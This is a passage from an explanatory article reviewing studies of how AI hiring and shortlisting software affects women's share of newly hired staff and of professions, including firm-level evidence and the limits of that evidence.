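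The result depends on the assumption that one generation's success lowers the next generation's costs, but it shows why software that treats equally skilled applicants equally might not be enough to change women's share of a profession. By the same logic, a tool that favours women in a male-dominated field could have effects that outlast it, if it leads more women to train.

### After the shortlist

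Managers' later choices can undo a screening tool's effect, whether it favoured women or men. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) examines the common policy of shortlisting equal numbers of women and men. If 20 women and 80 men apply and the software shortlists the best five of each, the women come from the top quarter of their group and the men from the top sixteenth. A manager who looks for the same qualities as the software will then tend to pick a man. The study finds that the policy fails to increase the diversity of hires when the software's scores and the manager's judgements are closely related. Having the software select for qualities the manager doesn't already assess works better.

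Managers may also refuse a tool that reduces the number of women they hire. In *Gender Representation and the Adoption of Hiring Algorithms* (2023), around 400 managers and executives built and evaluated hiring algorithms for a firm, and they were half as likely to recommend one that lowered the number of women hired. This would weaken the loop, as long as employers check a tool's effect on women before buying it.

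### Before and after adoption

No study appears to measure women's share of a whole occupation before and after its employers adopted hiring software. The nearest evidence comes from individual companies. In a doctoral thesis, *Artificial intelligence, gender and work*, Pisanelli (2023) followed some of the largest American and European companies from 2013 to 2021. By the end, 47 of them used AI in hiring. Pisanelli matched these with similar companies that did not, and compared how women's share of newly hired managers changed in each group. Adoption was associated with a rise of 1.5 percentage points (standard error 0.6).

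That is evidence against a downward spiral, but it is weak. Pisanelli identified adopters from their annual reports, which don't reliably show what the software did or whether the company used it to hire managers. When she gave the adopters random adoption dates as a check, the estimate was again 1.5 points, though no longer statistically significant. If adoption caused the rise, the estimate should have shrunk, even though some random dates would fall close to the real ones. Companies that adopt AI may have been hiring more women anyway. If managers avoid tools that reduce female hires, adoption would also look better for women than it would be for a typical employer.

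Women average only 2.6% of newly hired managers in the data, which is implausibly low for companies of this size, so the variable may not measure what its name suggests.

De Stefano, Hurlin and colleagues had better records, but from only one employer, a multinational retailer. They studied more than 30,000 applications for jobs in France between January 2020 and April 2022, and compared openings where software assessed every applicant with similar openings where it assessed none. Women were less likely than men to be hired, and the researchers found no evidence that the software reduced this penalty. Hiring managers seem to have disregarded its assessments. If managers ignore the scores, the software will have little effect on women's share of the staff, whether or not it is biased.

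Occupational statistics are unlikely to settle the question. In the example with the 4.8-point gap, women's share fell by half a percentage point in ten years, and changes in training or retirement could easily hide a fall that small. Records that follow applicants from the shortlist to the job would be more useful. LISER (2026), a research institute in Luxembourg, describes a study that uses such records from Restworld, an Italian job platform for hotels and restaurants that moved in stages from human to AI shortlisting. The study covers more than 250,000 applications and finds that interview and hiring rates rose for both Italians and migrants, but it reports no results for women.
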